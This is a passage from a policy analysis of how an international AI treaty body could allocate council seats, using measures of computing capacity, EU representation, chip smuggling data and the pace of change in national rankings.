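Still, a separate class of seats for chip suppliers could become outdated, as the one for uranium producers did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs to chips: advanced processors, memory, and the packaging that joins them. A shortage of one could ease while a shortage of another got worse, and electricity might matter more than any of them within a few years. A general phrase such as "including the production of advanced chips and the equipment to make them" would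 give the Netherlands credit without guaranteeing it a seat.

### Gulf states and foreign-owned computing power

Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt AI campus. The Emirati company G42 is to build it and run it with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimated in 2025 that the finished site could equal 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. The whole world had the equivalent of about 17 million at the end of 2025. If the campus is completed, the United Arab Emirates would rank very high on computing capacity by location, even if American companies owned or used most of it.

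Location, ownership and use can each give a different ranking. About 10 per cent of computing capacity is located in China, but Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI also found that five American companies owned 71 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, so an ownership test would miss two of the most important users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a location test can also miss users, because customers can use many of these systems remotely, for example through cloud services.

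Liu and Turobov distinguish activities on a country's territory from those of companies with headquarters there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov note that neither kind of link proves government control.

The right measure depends on what the agency does. Inspectors need permission to enter a building, so a body that inspects data centres has good reason to count computing power by location. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could admit inspectors to a data centre on its territory, or cut off the electricity, whoever owned the chips. A body that limits what developers may train should give more weight to the developers' home governments, which can regulate them directly.

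A state could also lose a seat that is based on location. The Gulf campuses depend on American chips, and the United States can refuse to license their export. A Gulf state on the council may hesitate to vote against the United States if it could lose the chips that qualify it for the seat. Malaysia, where Oracle and other American companies were expanding their data centres (Taipei Times, 2025), would be in a similar position.

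### Europe as one actor or twenty-seven

Germany, France and the Netherlands, all EU members, take three of the ten places in the computing ranking. If the EU counted as one actor, it would have at least 1,461 data centres and rank second. The ten would then be the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, China, Canada, Australia, Russia, Japan, Brazil and Mexico. India and South Africa would again get regional places, making twelve seats. The EU would go from three seats to one, and Mexico would gain a seat.

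Europe does not rival the leaders whether it is counted as a single actor or as separate states. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of AI computing capacity at roughly 5 per cent. As a single actor, Europe would probably hold a clear third place. If its capacity is divided among national governments, most of their shares are too small to rank with confidence.

EU governments would have good reasons to remain separate members. Together they would have 27 votes in a ballot of the whole membership, while the EU as a single member would have one. The EU would also not fit into the IAEA's areas, which put Germany in Western Europe and Poland in Eastern Europe, so it would have to choose one or be an exception. But many of Europe's rules on AI come from EU law, so a national representative might be unable to promise much without the EU's agreement.

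One compromise is the arrangement at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The EU is a member alongside its member states, and either the EU or the states vote on a given matter, depending on which has authority over it. An AI treaty could use this arrangement in the plenary body and still limit EU countries to one or two seats on the council.

### Companies and secrets

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. South Korea ranks third largely because of one firm, LG AI Research, which made four of the five models credited to the country. If LG changed its plans, South Korea could drop into the group with one model each. The counting rules can also matter. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Stanford HAI classes its research under Google when counting by organisation, and credits Britain with only one model when counting by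 country.

Much of the evidence is also secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most demanding models or how long they took to train. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Outsiders can estimate the computing power behind a model, but Stanford HAI says recent comparisons between the United States and China "cannot be fully substantiated". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the leading developers use, which is useful but no substitute for an official register.

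The figures for China are particularly uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the country's recorded clusters as a lower bound because so little is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about a third of China's total and nearly 4 per cent of the world's capacity at the time. China would be second with or without these chips, but an error of that size would decide whether a state in eighth place got a seat.

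Smuggling can also distort a transit country's figures. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. An official who relied on Malaysia's records might count chips that had already left the country as Malaysia's.

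An AI agency could collect better data than anyone has now if states declared their large computing sites and its inspectors checked them. This would also discourage exaggeration, because a government that claimed more chips to win a seat would expose more sites to inspection. States would be more tempted to hide chips, since a state with a safe seat would lose nothing by under-reporting unless the inspectors caught it.

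### How fast the rankings change

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued, it would grow by the following amounts over the intervals that matter at the IAEA and ICAO.

| Interval | Length | Growth in quarterly sales |
|---|---|---|
| One designated term at the IAEA | 1 year | 2.5 times |
| One full Council term at ICAO | 3 years | 16 times |
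| Ratification of the IAEA amendment for China's seat | 5 years 3 months | about 120 times |
| Ratification of ICAO's latest enlargement | 9 years 8 months | about 7,000 times |

The last two figures show that a council could learn little about current capacity from an old ranking. By the time a slow amendment came into force, almost all the chips on which the original ranking was based would be obsolete. The figures are not forecasts, since growth at this rate would run into limits on factories and electricity.

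Fast growth doesn't necessarily change the order. The United States and China have remained the top two in computing capacity while the total has multiplied. Poleg, using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, found that they account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Their order is less secure on model performance, but both would qualify whichever was ahead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and the American lead was 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

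Lower in the ranking, states' positions can change a great deal in a few years. Britain, Germany and Japan were traditional supercomputing powers, but by 2025 they had only a marginal share of AI supercomputing. A single project could also move a state several places. In 2025 Epoch AI's dataset listed a supercomputer that Reliance Industries planned to open in India in 2027, with an estimated capacity of 1.1 million H100s. That is more than 6 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, although it will be a smaller share when it opens.

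Yearly designation could, in principle, keep up with such changes. The IAEA Board designates members in June for a term that ends about fifteen months later, so the data would not be badly out of date. A three-year term would be too long for states near the cutoff but harmless for the top two. Treaty amendment is far too slow for deciding which states qualify and is better kept for changes to the basic structure.

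Members could change too often. If tenth place switched between Japan and the United Arab Emirates every year based on uncertain estimates, neither would have time to learn the work. A council could average the figures over three years, or require a challenger to lead by a clear margin before replacing a sitting member.

### What a drafter has to decide

The drafter must first choose between a ranking and a threshold. A ranking fixes the number of seats but forces the council to separate states that are nearly equal. A threshold, such as 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, lets the number vary. If capacity is counted by location, that threshold would currently admit the United States and China, and perhaps the EU as a single actor. This fits the current distribution of capacity better than a list of ten, although a state just below the threshold would still complain. With either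 method, the drafter should specify whether computing power is counted by location, ownership or use, and how much credit states receive for chip production.

The outgoing council or the plenary body could apply the test. The council knows the subject but would be judging its own members. The plenary body has a broader mandate, but its members may vote for reasons that have little to do with AI. A third option is to have independent experts publish the figures and let the council decide, with written reasons and a right of appeal. This would be slower, but the experts could publish new figures every year without the council having to reconsider every seat.

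A two-year term is a reasonable compromise between keeping the data current and letting members gain experience. A yearly review could still apply to any state that had fallen well below the line. Elected members should have terms at least as long as those of designated members, or the leading states would gain a further advantage through experience.

Regional places need more thought than they got in 1956. If *N* is five, all three indicators produce five regional places out of ten, and there is little evidence about which state leads in most of those regions. Letting the states of each region elect their representative would be more honest than having a council pretend to measure a lead. The treaty should also assign every member to a region when it joins. Otherwise Israel, which has a strong technology industry but belongs to no IAEA area, could be shut out again.

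The treaty should state the grounds for removal separately from the test of which states are advanced. Refusing inspectors or hiding a large training run would be obvious grounds. Invading a neighbour is a harder case, and if negotiators avoid it, later governments will have to argue about it using whatever wording the treaty contains. Suspending a state's vote may be better than removing the state, because it would still attend meetings and inspectors would have someone to deal with. Requiring a two-thirds majority of the plenary body would make suspension difficult but possible, provided the accused state could not block it.

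Finally, the number of seats must be able to change without an amendment that takes a decade to ratify. The treaty could let the plenary body add or remove a few seats by a two-thirds vote, up to a fixed maximum. At the IAEA, only the number of designated seats can vary without an amendment. An AI treaty could require at least one new elected seat for every new designated one, so that giving a rising AI power a seat did not reduce everyone else's share of the votes.
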